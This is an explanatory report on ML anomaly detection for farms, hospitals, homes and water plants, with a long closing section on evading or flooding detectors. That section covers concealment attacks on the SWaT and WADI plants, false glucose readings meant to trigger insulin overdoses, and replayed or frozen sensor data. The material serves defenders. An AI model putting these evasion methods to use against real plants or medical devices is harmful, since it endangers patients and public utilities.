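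| Gated recurrent unit (a recurrent network) | 5.4 | 44 | 19 |

In one example, an engine had 112 cycles left when the attack began, but the recurrent network's prediction jumped to about 200. After a 20-cycle attack, the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover, so even a brief attack could delay an urgent repair.

The jump can also help the defender notice the attack. An engine's remaining life should fall as it runs, so a large increase in the prediction without a repair is a reason to check the sensors. This rule would miss an attacker who made the prediction fall too slowly. Real sensors can also be wrong by more than 0.05%, so a network this sensitive might be unreliable even without an attacker. A slightly less accurate version of the recurrent network withstood the attacks better than the most accurate one. A buyer should therefore test how far a prediction moves when a few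 sensors are slightly wrong.

A follow-up, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), studied false readings designed to mislead a particular model. It considered attackers who know how the model works and attackers who don't. The false values often stayed within the sensors' normal limits.

Predictions for the same simulated engines can be wrong even when nobody tampers with the data. A more recent model, from *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025), gave false warnings for 3 of 75 engines that did not need maintenance and missed 1 of 25 that did. With so few engines, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The model also overestimated the remaining life of 35 engines, by up to 50 cycles.

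### A detector in a greenhouse

Farm detectors can monitor the crop for problems as well as the equipment. The survey *AI in Agriculture* (2025) mentions unusual leaf temperatures and soil moisture as early signs of pests or drought. Few public recordings are available for testing such detectors, and no farm dataset appears to be as widely used as SWaT.

For *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection in Smart Farming Ecosystem* (2021), Adkisson, Kimmell and colleagues collected their own data around one plant in a university greenhouse in Tennessee. They recorded air quality, light, soil moisture, temperature and humidity once a minute for 13 days in April and May, which gave 17,349 rows. The dataset is available on request by e-mail.

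The work shows how difficult it can be to collect reliable farm data. Most of the sensors cost less than $10 and tended to fail after long exposure to heat and moisture. Cables came loose, sometimes without anyone noticing until the next visit. The greenhouse's Wi-Fi was unreliable, so the researchers stored the data on site. Soil moisture readings changed sharply between the two recording periods, perhaps because someone had put the sensor back in a different position.

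The researchers trained an autoencoder on normal readings and tested it on data from 10 to 13 April. It reached 98.98% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.91. Precision and recall were 0.90 and 0.93, but the text and the chart differ on which was which. Either way, the figures imply about six to nine falsely flagged minutes a day.

However, the test doesn't show that the autoencoder was better than simple limits. The researchers labelled a reading as anomalous if it crossed a limit they had chosen, such as a temperature below 54°F (12°C), so a program that applied the same limits would have scored 100%. The researchers point out that the temperature limit would need to change with location and season. A better test would use faults that fixed limits can't catch, such as soil that stays dry after the irrigation has run.

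### The seasonal problem

Suppose a detector trains in January, when a greenhouse averages 18°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. It calculates

score = |reading − 18| / 2

and raises an alarm above 3. In July the greenhouse is at 27°C. The score is 4.5, so the detector flags every reading although nothing is wrong. A threshold of 5 would stop the July alarms, but next January the heating could fail and the temperature drop to 8°C before the detector reacted.

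Adding the outdoor temperature solves the problem. Suppose the detector learns that

expected indoor temperature = 17 + 0.4 × outdoor temperature.

It then predicts 18°C indoors when it is 2.5°C outside, and 27°C when it is 25°C outside, so the July reading is no longer suspicious. To learn this relation, it needs training data that include warm weather.

The outdoor sensor now has to be trustworthy too. If direct sunlight makes it read 35°C when the air is at 25°C, the detector predicts 31°C indoors. A failed fan could then let the greenhouse get 4°C too hot without triggering an alarm. An attacker who falsified the outdoor reading could hide overheating in the same way. Operators could check the reading against a second outdoor sensor or a local weather report.

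Another solution is to keep retraining on recent data. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a greenhouse platform with an autoencoder trained on the last 14 days. If the greenhouse warms by 9°C over six months, or about 0.05°C a day, the average of the last 14 days is only about 0.35°C behind the current temperature, too little to cause an alarm. As with other automatic retraining, slow drift in a faulty sensor could also go unnoticed. The platform therefore compares sensors with each other, which should reveal the drift unless they all drift together.

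The platform only sends alerts at its first level of autonomy. At the second, it also recommends actions, such as lowering the night temperature, and gives a confidence score for each. It learns from the recommendations that growers dismiss, which should reduce false alarms. But if growers dismiss good recommendations, the platform could stop making them.

### Irrigation, livestock and machinery

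*Operational machine learning for park-scale irrigation to support urban cooling* (2025) describes a system that monitors soil moisture in a park, using a method that could also suit a farm. Simple rules first check for missing data, impossible values, sudden spikes and readings that have barely changed for 120 hours. Two learned checks follow, an isolation forest and a 24-hour forecast. Both use the difference between a reading and an earlier one from the same point in a seasonal pattern. Comparing a reading with one from the same hour last week, for example, removes most of the change between winter and summer.

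If either learned check finds a fault, the system replaces the sensor's readings with an estimate based on related sensors until someone restores the sensor. This keeps the irrigation running, but staff still need an alert or they may never repair the sensor. Seedlings in a hot greenhouse could die in less than five days without water, so the 120-hour rule might also be too slow for them.

With livestock, the detector has to allow for differences between animals. If a collar records a cow walking much less than usual, the cow may be lame, the herd may have moved indoors, or the collar may have slipped. Comparing the cow with its own past and with the rest of the herd that day helps to rule out a move indoors. A test should put each animal's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, as Poland and colleagues did with machines.

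Tractors and harvesters can use the same kinds of condition monitoring as factory machines. But a harvester may run for only a few weeks a year, so collecting enough data on normal operation takes much longer. Its readings also change with the crop and the ground, much as a press's readings change with the product.

### Staff, data and dependence on vendors

The table compares a large factory with a small or medium-sized farm. Its entries are generalisations, and a large commercial greenhouse may have more in common with the factory than with the farm.

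| | Factory | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on hand | Technicians on shift, sometimes with a control centre | A few people, often far from the sensors |
| Connectivity | Mostly wired networks inside the plant | Weak Wi-Fi or mobile coverage in places |
| Control of the data | Often in the company's own systems | Often in an equipment vendor's app or online service |
| Cost of a missed fault | Stopped production, damaged machines, possible injury | Dead animals, or a crop that can't be replaced until next season |
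| Bargaining power with vendors | Enough to set some conditions | Little |

A farm detector should run on site and keep working when the internet connection fails. It should also report missing data as a fault. The few alarms that need immediate action, such as one for a ventilation failure in a livestock building, should reach someone by a route that doesn't depend on the farm's Wi-Fi.

Dependence on vendors can limit the data available to a detector. Adkisson and colleagues had no access to the software of their temperature and humidity sensor, which recorded only once every ten minutes. To match the other data, they copied each reading into ten one-minute rows. A detector that uses the copied rows can't pick up a temperature change until the next real reading. Normal data may also suddenly look anomalous if a vendor's software update changes how a sensor rounds or averages its readings.

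Large manufacturers have more control. BMW analyses the data on its own cloud platform and has begun to require in its tenders that new conveyors be compatible with predictive maintenance. Benteler collects readings through OPC UA, a common industrial data standard, and through proprietary tools. A factory can also add sensors to old machines that don't provide enough data, as von Enzberg and colleagues note.

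A farm or small factory is unlikely to be able to negotiate its own contract terms, but it can compare vendors before buying. It should ask whether it can export the original readings, how often the sensor records, and whether the data stay available if the subscription ends or the vendor closes its online service. It should also look for a contract that says who may use the data and requires the vendor to give notice of updates that change the readings. If the vendor needs remote access for repairs, the buyer should be able to switch it off between visits.

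## Hospitals and homes

Hospitals can use two kinds of anomaly detector. A traffic detector monitors the network messages of connected medical devices, such as infusion pumps and heart monitors, for signs of an intruder. A patient-reading detector checks whether the heart rates, glucose levels and other values that these devices report are plausible. In homes, similar detectors check whether the states of lights, locks and sensors are consistent, but there is usually no trained person to investigate an alarm.

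A hospital may need both kinds of detector, because each misses attacks that the other could find. *HealthGuard* (Newaz, Sikder and colleagues, 2019) recounts how ransomware shut down the network of the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center for ten days in 2016, leaving staff unable to open medical records or use medical equipment. An attack like this needn't change any patient's readings, so a detector that monitors only those readings would give no warning. A false glucose value, however, can travel in an ordinary message, so a detector that monitors only network traffic could miss it.

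### Watching the traffic of medical devices

Researchers often test network traffic detectors on CICIoMT2024, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026) describes the dataset's 25 real and 15 simulated devices, which include a baby monitor, a sleep ring and a heart-rate armband. The devices communicate over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices. The dataset has 18 attacks in five categories: flooding from one source, flooding from many sources, network scanning, attacks on MQTT, and spoofing, in which the attacker impersonates a device.

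High scores on this dataset are easy to get, because most of the records are floods, which are easy to detect. If a monitor normally sends one message a second and suddenly receives a thousand, a fixed limit of ten messages a second would catch the attack. *Securing Healthcare with Deep Learning* (2024) lists 230,339 benign records and up to 1,998,026 for a single type of flood. On those two classes alone, a program that labelled every record an attack would be 90% accurate and have an F1 of 0.95. Spoofing has only 17,791 records, so a detector could miss all of them and still be 99% accurate. A hospital should ask for the recall on each type of attack and the false positive rate on benign traffic.

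The Bluetooth recordings contain only one kind of attack, a flood, so a good score on them is no evidence that a detector would notice someone altering glucose readings on their way to a phone.

Normal traffic also depends on what a device is doing. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in IoMT Networks using Ensemble AI Models* (2025) points out that CICIoMT2024 includes recordings of active and idle devices. If a monitor sends one message a minute when idle and one a second when in use, its traffic rises sixtyfold whenever a nurse connects it to a patient. A detector trained mostly on idle devices would raise an alarm each time.

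More recent work uses more varied data. *A Robust Cross-Domain IDS using BiGRU-LSTM-Attention for Medical and Industrial IoT Security* (2025) tests its detector on CICIoMT2024 and on industrial traffic. *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026) uses MedSec-25, a dataset of 554,534 samples in which the attacker scans the network, gains access, moves to other devices and then steals data. This sequence is a more useful test than a flood because an alarm during the scan would give staff time to stop the theft.

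However, MedSec-25 also comes from a laboratory, where Raspberry Pi computers connected to medical sensors stand in for a hospital's equipment. A working hospital has old machines, visiting engineers and software updates that every pump of one model downloads on the same night. A silent run on the hospital's own network would show how many false alarms these cause.

### A glucose monitor and an insulin pump

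Some people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor and use an insulin pump. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a learned model can connect the two. The monitor sends readings over Bluetooth to a phone app, which forwards them to a server. There, a model uses recent readings, meals and insulin doses to predict the glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app then recommends a dose to the patient or sends it straight to the pump.

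Elnawawy and colleagues classify blood glucose below 70 to 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as low. They classify it as high above 125 mg/dL in someone who hasn't eaten and above 180 mg/dL after a meal. A reading of 150 mg/dL is therefore high before breakfast but normal after lunch, so a detector needs data on when the patient ate.

Some readings are implausible whatever the patient has eaten. Suppose a patient's glucose level has never risen by more than 15 mg/dL between readings, which come every five minutes. A jump from 90 to 200 is then probably a sensor fault or a falsified reading. But if an attacker raises the reading by 10 mg/dL each time, it reaches 200 after 55 minutes without any unusually large step. A detector that also uses meals and insulin doses is more likely to catch this, because a long rise is unusual in someone who has just taken insulin and eaten nothing. The patient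 can check with a finger-prick test, which doesn't rely on the monitor.

Normal levels also differ between patients. The table shows two invented patients and how many standard deviations two readings lie from each one's average.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average level (mg/dL) | 110 | 170 |
| Standard deviation (mg/dL) | 15 | 45 |
| Score for a reading of 190 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Score for a reading of 60 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

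With a threshold of 3, the detector correctly flags a glucose reading of 190 for patient A but not for patient B. But it misses B's low of 60 because B's glucose varies so much. A reading can be statistically normal for a patient and still be dangerous, so a learned detector should run alongside a fixed alarm for low glucose.

Forecasts don't remove this problem. The prediction models that Elnawawy and colleagues studied had an average error of about 18 mg/dL when forecasting half an hour ahead. A detector that compares readings with such forecasts might have to tolerate errors three times as large, or 54 mg/dL, to avoid constant false alarms. An attacker could then report a true level of 80 as 130 without raising an alarm. In a fasting patient, 130 counts as high and could lead to an unnecessary dose.

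Missing low glucose does far more harm than a false alarm, so it is reasonable to accept more false alarms about lows than about highs. Insulin lowers glucose, and a dose given to someone whose level is already low can be fatal. A false alarm usually leads only to a finger-prick test. But if the software stops the pump at every false alarm, glucose climbs, and a patient woken every night for nothing may switch the alarms off. At 288 readings a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces nearly three false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1% produces about two a week.

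### How easily false readings mislead the model

Elnawawy and colleagues simulated an attack meant to cause an overdose. They assumed the attacker could alter the monitor's readings over Bluetooth and read the patient's meals and doses from a compromised phone, but did not know the model's structure. They used eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Because the commercial app's model is confidential, they attacked a published one. The table shows how often the model wrongly predicted high glucose for the least and most vulnerable patients.

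| True level | Before eating | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67% to 100% | 44% to 98% |
| Low | 72% to 100% | 28% to 100% |

The attack worked better before meals because a smaller change was enough to make the glucose level look high. The researchers suspect that some patients were harder to attack because their richer records produced a more robust model, but six patients are too few to confirm this. The limits they describe restrict the size of the false readings but not how fast the readings change, so a simple check for sudden jumps might have caught some. They knew of no real attack on a glucose management system.

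The attack used the link between a monitor and an app, which often come from different manufacturers, and didn't require breaking into the pump or the server. One app that Elnawawy and colleagues examined works with nine models of continuous monitor, and its developer can't know which one a patient will choose. Small weaknesses can also combine. Being able to read a pump's commands seems a minor problem when the pump is considered alone, but it helps an attacker choose false glucose readings that will produce a larger dose.

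A review of 20 medical devices that use machine learning and are approved by US regulators found that manufacturers rarely considered the security of connected equipment. A clinic should therefore assess the exact combination of monitor, phone, app and pump that its patients will use.

### Comparing several vital signs

Several readings together are harder to falsify than one. If a heart monitor reports a sudden fall in heart rate while blood oxygen and brain activity stay normal, the heart monitor is probably wrong. HealthGuard, the 2019 system, puts readings from eight kinds of device into one row of data per minute and looks for combinations that don't fit a known illness or activity.

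Newaz and colleagues tested HealthGuard on 17,000 benign records and 3,000 simulated attacks. The attacks injected false readings, kept a device from sleeping or disabled it. The best model, a neural network, was 91% accurate with eight devices and 81% accurate with four. But the readings came from separate public databases, so a record could combine one person's heart rate with another's glucose level. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well HealthGuard would recognise the way one patient's vital signs change together.

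The benign records included heart attacks and strokes, because HealthGuard has to distinguish a real emergency from a faked one. It can alert staff and block automatic treatment that it classifies as the result of an attack. Accuracy on benign records was 90% to 93%. If every error raised an alarm, even a 7% error rate would mean about 100 alarms a day for one patient, and some could block treatment the patient needed.

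In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, the same team (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) later attacked models that recognise a patient's condition from readings like these. In their experiments, an attacker who knew the model completely reduced a decision tree's accuracy from 90% to 58%. An attacker without that knowledge reduced a random forest's accuracy from 90% to 78%. Making a model give one chosen wrong diagnosis was much harder and worked at most 20% of the time.

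They also altered part of the training data. With 30% altered, the random forest lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy, but the three other models lost 27 or 28. Removing devices made evasion less successful, although HealthGuard had worked better with more devices. Extra devices give a detector more readings to compare, but an attacker who controls them can also change more values, so a hospital gains most from extra sensors when one intrusion can't reach all of them.

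### Learning the order of events in a home

A smart home has devices such as motion sensors, door contacts, lights and plugs, and a platform that runs rules like "turn on the hall light when someone enters". A sequence detector learns which events normally follow each other. Suppose the hall sensor detected motion within a minute after 196 of the last 200 front door openings. The estimated probability of an opening without motion is then 2%, so such an opening gets a high anomaly score.

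*Aegis* (2019) applies this idea with a Markov chain, a model of how likely each state of the home is to follow the current one. It reports accuracy and F-scores above 95% in tests with real users. ARGUS (2023) uses an autoencoder with recurrent units, which can account for longer sequences. *Make Your Home Safe* (2024) criticises both for ignoring the timing of events and the difference between common and rare behaviour. For example, someone who makes coffee every morning but irons once a month could get an alarm for ironing.

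*HAWatcher* (Fu, Zeng and Du, 2021) reduced false alarms by using the home's automation rules as well as its records. If a rule closes a water valve when a sensor detects a leak, the detector checks that the valve reports closing. A home platform can supply these rules, whereas industrial operators often keep PLC code secret. The detector also generates likely relations from the type and location of each device, then keeps those that the records support. In the most complex home, it considered 2,398 possible relations and kept 130, including those from the rules.

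The researchers installed the system in four occupied homes with one or two residents each. In the most complex home, they trained it for three weeks and tested it in the fourth week. It caught 94% of the anomalies they introduced, such as false door openings and lost messages, with an average precision of 98%. They also measured how the length of training affected performance in the test week.

| Days of training | Recall | False alarms in the test week |
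|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 212 |
| 6 | 86% | 147 |
| 9 | 94% | 15 |
| 15 | 94% | 4 |

Four false alarms a week is 0.57 a day, compared with 159 a day for a one-class support vector machine on the same data. But Fu and colleagues counted nine other alarms as correct that were about sensors reporting late. If a resident considered those false too, the rate would be almost two a day. Precision would also be far lower in a home with one real anomaly a month, with only about one alarm in 18 correct.

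The researchers changed five rules, such as how long a light stays on after the last movement, and collected a day of data for each. Their own detector raised no false alarms, while the support vector machine raised 10 to 30 per change.

### Checking a door against other sensors

A detector can check whether an event left physical traces, rather than learn what usually happens next. When a door opens, the air pressure and light in the room may change, and a microphone may pick up the sound. If a door contact reports an opening but no other sensor detects a change, the report may be false.

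Suppose the pressure sensor reacts to 95% of real openings and the microphone to 90%. In a minute when the door stays shut, they react 5% and 10% of the time for other reasons. If the sensors react independently, the chance that both stay quiet is

- 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 if the door really opened;
- 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 if it stayed shut.

Silence from both is therefore 171 times as likely after a false report as after a real one.

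*Peeves* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested this approach with 48 sensors and 22 types of event over two weeks. For 15 types, the approach detected more than 99.9% of false reports without rejecting any real event. These are excellent results, but an office used by four people stood in for the home. It had no pets, children or cooking, and few homes have 48 sensors.

The researchers also considered an attacker who can read the live sensor data and waits for a moment when a false report would look real. In the invented example, both sensors react by chance in 0.5% of minutes, so the attacker would wait 200 minutes on average. In the experiment, such an attacker also had to wait a long time and could fake only a few types of event.

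Birnbach and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter the sensors used for checking. Their follow-up, *Haunted house*, drops this assumption and also covers masking, in which an attacker hides a real event, such as a burglar opening a door. To detect masking, the system must reverse the check and look for a change in pressure and sound without a reported opening. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* notes that events and sensors in a home interact in complex ways. For example, wind through a window could produce traces similar to those of a door opening.

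### Habits, guests and cheap devices

A home has fewer devices than a water plant, but its normal operation is less regular. All four false alarms in Fu and colleagues' test week came from changes in what residents did. Two came from one occasion when residents stood outside for more than a minute before opening the front door. The other two came when residents left the door open for a long time. Fifteen days of training would also miss most holidays, illnesses and changes of season.

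Guests break relations that hold for residents. The detector learned, for example, that the front door opens only when at least one resident's arrival sensor is at home. A neighbour who came in to feed the cat while the residents were away would break this relation. A weekly cleaner could cause an alarm every week unless the residents can register the visits with the detector in advance.

Cheap devices also fail in ways that look like attacks. Users of one popular platform have reported lights that came on by themselves at night and phones that were late to register an arrival. In the Oxford office, a window blind acknowledged commands without moving, and a radiator kept heating because a pin in its valve was blocked. A plant would send a technician to find the cause, but a resident may not know whether to replace a battery, change a password or call the police.

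Fu and colleagues suggest asking residents for feedback and disabling or retesting relations that cause false alarms. This would help when residents' habits change, but if someone mistakenly dismisses several alarms about a faulty lock, the detector may stop reporting the fault. It would be safer to let feedback silence alarms about lights and routines but not about locks, heaters or water valves.

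### The privacy cost of a household model

To recognise unusual behaviour, a detector has to learn when residents sleep, leave and come home. The resulting model is private information. A burglar could use it to find out when the house is empty, and an abusive partner could use it to monitor someone. A detailed record of movements around the home would reveal much more than the electricity data that Sacramento's utility based its tips to police on.

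Some of the privacy risk comes from sending events to an online platform. *PFirewall* filters them before they leave the home and passes on only what the platform needs. In four homes, this reduced the data sent by 97% and made it harder to infer what residents were doing. Filtering would also leave a detector on the platform with fewer events to learn from, so detection and privacy are easier to combine if the detector runs on a hub inside the home.

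Fu and colleagues used no cameras or microphones, and their sound sensor reported only loudness, which would be enough to check whether a door had slammed. They also removed personal details from the records and stored them on an encrypted drive. A commercial product could delete raw events after training and let residents view or erase what it has learned. It should also erase the model when the home changes hands.

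### Alarms when no expert is present

A nurse on a night shift or a resident at home can't act on a message such as "anomaly score 4.7". Fu and colleagues' detector can identify the relation that failed, for example that a valve should have closed but didn't, so the resident knows what to check.

Whether a system acts automatically should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Wrongly shutting a water valve is a nuisance, but wrongly stopping an infusion pump could kill a patient. The same applies to rules that act on an unconfirmed event. If a home's back door unlocks whenever the front door opens, the system should first check other sensors to confirm that the front door has opened. Residents also need a key in case the system fails to confirm a real opening.

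The table suggests a response for each setting.

| | Hospital ward | Patient with an insulin pump at home | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Examine the patient and repeat the reading with another instrument | Do a finger-prick test | Look at the door, valve or heater named in the alarm |
| What the software can do alone | Alert the on-call engineer and block new connections to the device | Hold back extra insulin for a short time set by the clinic | Keep a door locked from outside, close a water valve |
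| What must keep working | Treatment and bedside alarms | The alarm for low glucose | Smoke alarms, exit from inside, enough heating for safety |
| If the cause stays unclear | Replace the device and keep the old one for investigation | Follow the clinic's plan for managing without the pump, and call its emergency number | Use manual controls and disconnect the device |

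## Attacks on a detector in service, and what reduces them

An attacker who can alter the readings that reach a working detector can make an attack look like normal operation, which researchers call evasion. The attacker can also use this access to trigger false alarms until staff ignore the detector or shut the plant down for no reason. Either way, staff can no longer treat the absence of alarms as evidence that the plant is safe.

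### What a quiet detector is worth

Suppose staff believe there is a 1% chance of an attack during a given shift. The detector raises an alarm in 80% of shifts with an attack and in 0.5% of shifts without one. If it stays quiet, the chance of an attack falls to

0.01 × 0.20 / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.995) = 0.0020, or 0.2%.

If an attacker can cut the detector's recall to 10%, the 0.20 in the formula becomes 0.90. The result is then 0.9%, so staff learn little from the quiet shift.

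| Recall | Chance of an attack after a quiet shift | Chance of an attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20% | 62% |
| 45% | 0.56% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.91% | 17% |
| 0.5% (same as the false positive rate) | 1.00% | 1% |

Staff rarely know whether an attacker can evade the detector. The 45% row assumes that half of all attackers can. A shift without alarms is then still mildly reassuring, but if an attack does take place during such a shift, there is an 82% chance that the attacker can evade the detector.

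After the first quiet shift, further quiet shifts add almost no information about whether an attack is under way, because false readings that score as normal on Monday will probably score as normal on Tuesday too. If the detector instead had an independent 80% chance of catching the attack in each shift, and the attack lasted five shifts, five quiet shifts would bring the chance of an attack below 0.001%.

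### Why the doubt spreads to the whole plant

When a detector raises no alarms, staff use that to justify other decisions, such as postponing an inspection, leaving a remote pumping station unattended or restarting equipment after an intrusion on the office network. If the true risk is 0.9% instead of the 0.2% they assumed, each of these decisions is more than four times as risky as they thought.

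Other systems also use the data that the detector reads. A false tank level that gets past the detector may appear on the operators' screens and go into the historian, where it can contaminate the next round of training data. Evidence that someone has got false readings past the detector is therefore a reason to check tanks, pumps and water quality directly.

Suppose a detector has raised no alarms for 90 days, and staff then discover that an intruder could have altered its data for the last 30. The plant may be in perfect condition, but the lack of alarms in those 30 days is no longer good evidence of that, though it is still evidence about the plant's condition during the first 60.

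### Provoking false alarms

Setting off a detector is easier than evading it, because a single implausible reading may be enough to trigger an alarm. *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study on SWaT in which attacks on invariants mined from data increased false alarms by up to 80%.

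An attacker can hide a real alarm by provoking false ones. Suppose an attacker causes 20 false alarms in a shift, and staff have time to check only four alarms, chosen at random. If the detector also flags the real attack, there are 21 alarms and staff have a 19% chance of checking the real one. A detector with 80% recall would therefore lead them to the attack only 15% of the time.

The attacker also gains if staff raise the threshold to stop the alarms. If raising it reduced recall from 80% to 60%, as in the earlier threshold example, the chance that a shift without alarms included an attack would double from 0.2% to 0.4%.

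If the detector can shut down equipment automatically, an attacker can stop the plant by causing a false alarm. Staff should therefore investigate a sudden rise in false alarms as a possible attack before they change the threshold. Requiring a second, independent sign of danger before the detector can trigger a shutdown is also safer, provided that the plant's ordinary safety systems can still act alone.

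### Attackers who know the detector

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) tested evasion of a recurrent-network detector on SWaT in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could predict the plant's behaviour, apart from random sensor noise. The attacker could change the readings that chosen devices sent to the detector, independently of what the PLCs received.

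Merging two pairs of back-to-back SWaT attacks left 34 attacks. When the detector monitored 12 sensors, it caught 24 of the attacks, and evasion hid 23 of those. The attacker had to falsify 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, 26 devices in all, it caught 29 attacks and evasion hid 27, with 3.74 falsified devices on average. The attacker therefore had to falsify less than one extra device per attack on average, although the detector monitored more than twice as many devices.

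Attacks that affected many sensors were harder to hide. To hide an attack that had raised alarms on at least six of the 12 sensors, the attacker had to falsify 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for other attacks. But in one attack on a tank, falsifying only the level sensor stopped alarms on four sensors. The detector used the tank level to forecast the other readings, so a false level also changed those forecasts.

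The evasion was also not fully reliable. Sensor noise that the attacker couldn't predict caused all three failures. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector of the same design on the same data, it caught 5 of the 23 hidden attacks in the first setting and 12 of the 27 in the second. Most of the attacks still went unseen, but an attacker with an old copy of the model can't be sure that an attack will get past the retrained one.

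### Attackers limited to some of the sensors

An intruder in a real plant may control only one pumping station. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this limits evasion. The main target was an autoencoder, tested on the WADI plant and on a new simulation of the BATADAL water network. The attacker had to produce false readings while the plant was running, and the readings had to agree with the plant's usual physical relations.

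*Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) reports the detector's recall against three attackers: one who knew the detector, one who had only recordings of normal operation, and one who replayed old readings. The table gives the results. Without evasion, recall was 0.68 on WADI and 0.60 on BATADAL.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Knew the detector | Had normal recordings | Replayed old readings |
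|---|---|---|---|
| WADI, 4 of 82 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| WADI, those on one PLC | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| WADI, 30 of 82 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| BATADAL, 4 of 43 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| BATADAL, those on one PLC | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| BATADAL, 25 of 43 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Replaying old readings often made attacks easier to detect when the attacker couldn't replay every sensor. When the attacker replayed 25 of the 43 BATADAL sensors, recall rose from 0.60 to 0.94 because the old readings contradicted the live ones. The researchers conclude that replay increases recall unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors, but their figures include exceptions. Replaying the sensors on one BATADAL PLC cut recall to 0.36, and replaying four on WADI cut it to 0.44.

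The one-PLC rows are probably the best guide for a plant, because the researchers picked the sensors for the other partial rows with hindsight, to suit the attacker. Most of the one-PLC results still assume that the attacker can read every sensor while altering only some. When an attacker without knowledge of the detector could read only the compromised PLC, recall was 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL, so limiting what an intruder can read helps a little.

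Such an attacker doesn't need much data. One who controlled every sensor and had 16 hours of normal WADI recordings still reduced the detector's recall to 0.24.

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live at WADI and manipulated the plant five times. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the researchers left its data alone and none when they altered the data. This shows that an attacker can alter readings fast enough to evade a detector on a running plant, but the attacker here controlled every sensor, and the researchers simulated intercepting the readings. The detector also raised too many false alarms for most control rooms, with two in seven hours of normal operation.

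### Attackers who know neither the model nor the plant

Simpler deceptions can work too. In *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2022) tested six detectors against an attacker who knew neither the plant's physics nor the detector's design. For each detector, at least one simple method worked better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks. Erba, whose thesis includes the same work, reports that even very basic attacks could reduce recall to zero.

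The study is useful to defenders because each method tests whether a detector notices a particular kind of contradiction:

- old readings on some sensors and live ones on others, which no longer agree;
- old readings in the wrong order, which change in ways the process can't;
- readings that stay frozen, which lack their usual variation.

An engineer can make these changes in a copy of the plant's records and see which ones raise an alarm. Frozen readings are especially important to test because an attacker can cause them just by interrupting communication. Erba notes that industrial devices often keep using the last value they received as if it were current. A simple alarm for lost data would catch this if it checks the time of the last real update.

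### Deciding which readings to check first

Few plants can verify every sensor. In October 2026, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, proposed a way to rank them. It starts from a decision that depends on the readings, such as whether a pump needs repair, and asks how visibly an attacker would have to change the data to alter that decision:

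margin = smallest change in the detector's residual / resulting change in the decision.

Suppose a detector reacts fully to changes in sensor A and only a tenth as much to changes in sensor B. A decision that depends equally on both has a margin of 1 for A and 0.1 for B. Staff should check B first, because a false reading there can do the same harm while causing a tenth of the response in the detector.

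Chebolu and colleagues tested the idea on a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensors. A PCA-based detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor. The researchers then examined groups of one to four sensors, each paired with a prediction about the condition of one component. In 64.7% of the pairs, an attacker could begin to change the prediction without changing the detector's residual. A detector can therefore catch most random errors and still miss a deliberate, coordinated change.

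A hidden failure occurs when the system reports a component as healthier than it is and the detector raises no alarm. The researchers tried to produce hidden failures in 680 cases and succeeded in 94. Checking ten cases in order of margin found a median of four failures, compared with two when starting with the cases already closest to an alarm and none when checking in random order.

But a simpler ranking, by how strongly each decision depends on the readings, also found four failures. After 100 checks, ranking by margin had found 15 failures and random order 13, so ranking matters mainly when staff can check only a few cases.

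The experiment didn't measure changes in recall, and the rig has no attacker on its network. The margin describes small changes around one operating state, so it can't give the probability of a successful attack. A plant could still use either ranking to decide where to put a second sensor.

### Would a real attacker need to do this?

There is a good argument that evasion should be a low priority. To falsify a detector's data, an intruder usually needs access to the plant's network and the ability to alter messages from its PLCs. Someone with that access may be able to reprogram a PLC or lock staff out, as attackers did in 2026. If the damage takes only seconds, the intruder doesn't need to hide it from the detector.

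Much simpler attacks also succeed. Moradpoor and colleagues describe one at the Post Rock Water District in Kansas in March 2019. A former employee logged in with a still-open account and disabled the process that makes water safe to drink. Closing the account would have prevented this, whatever detector the utility had.

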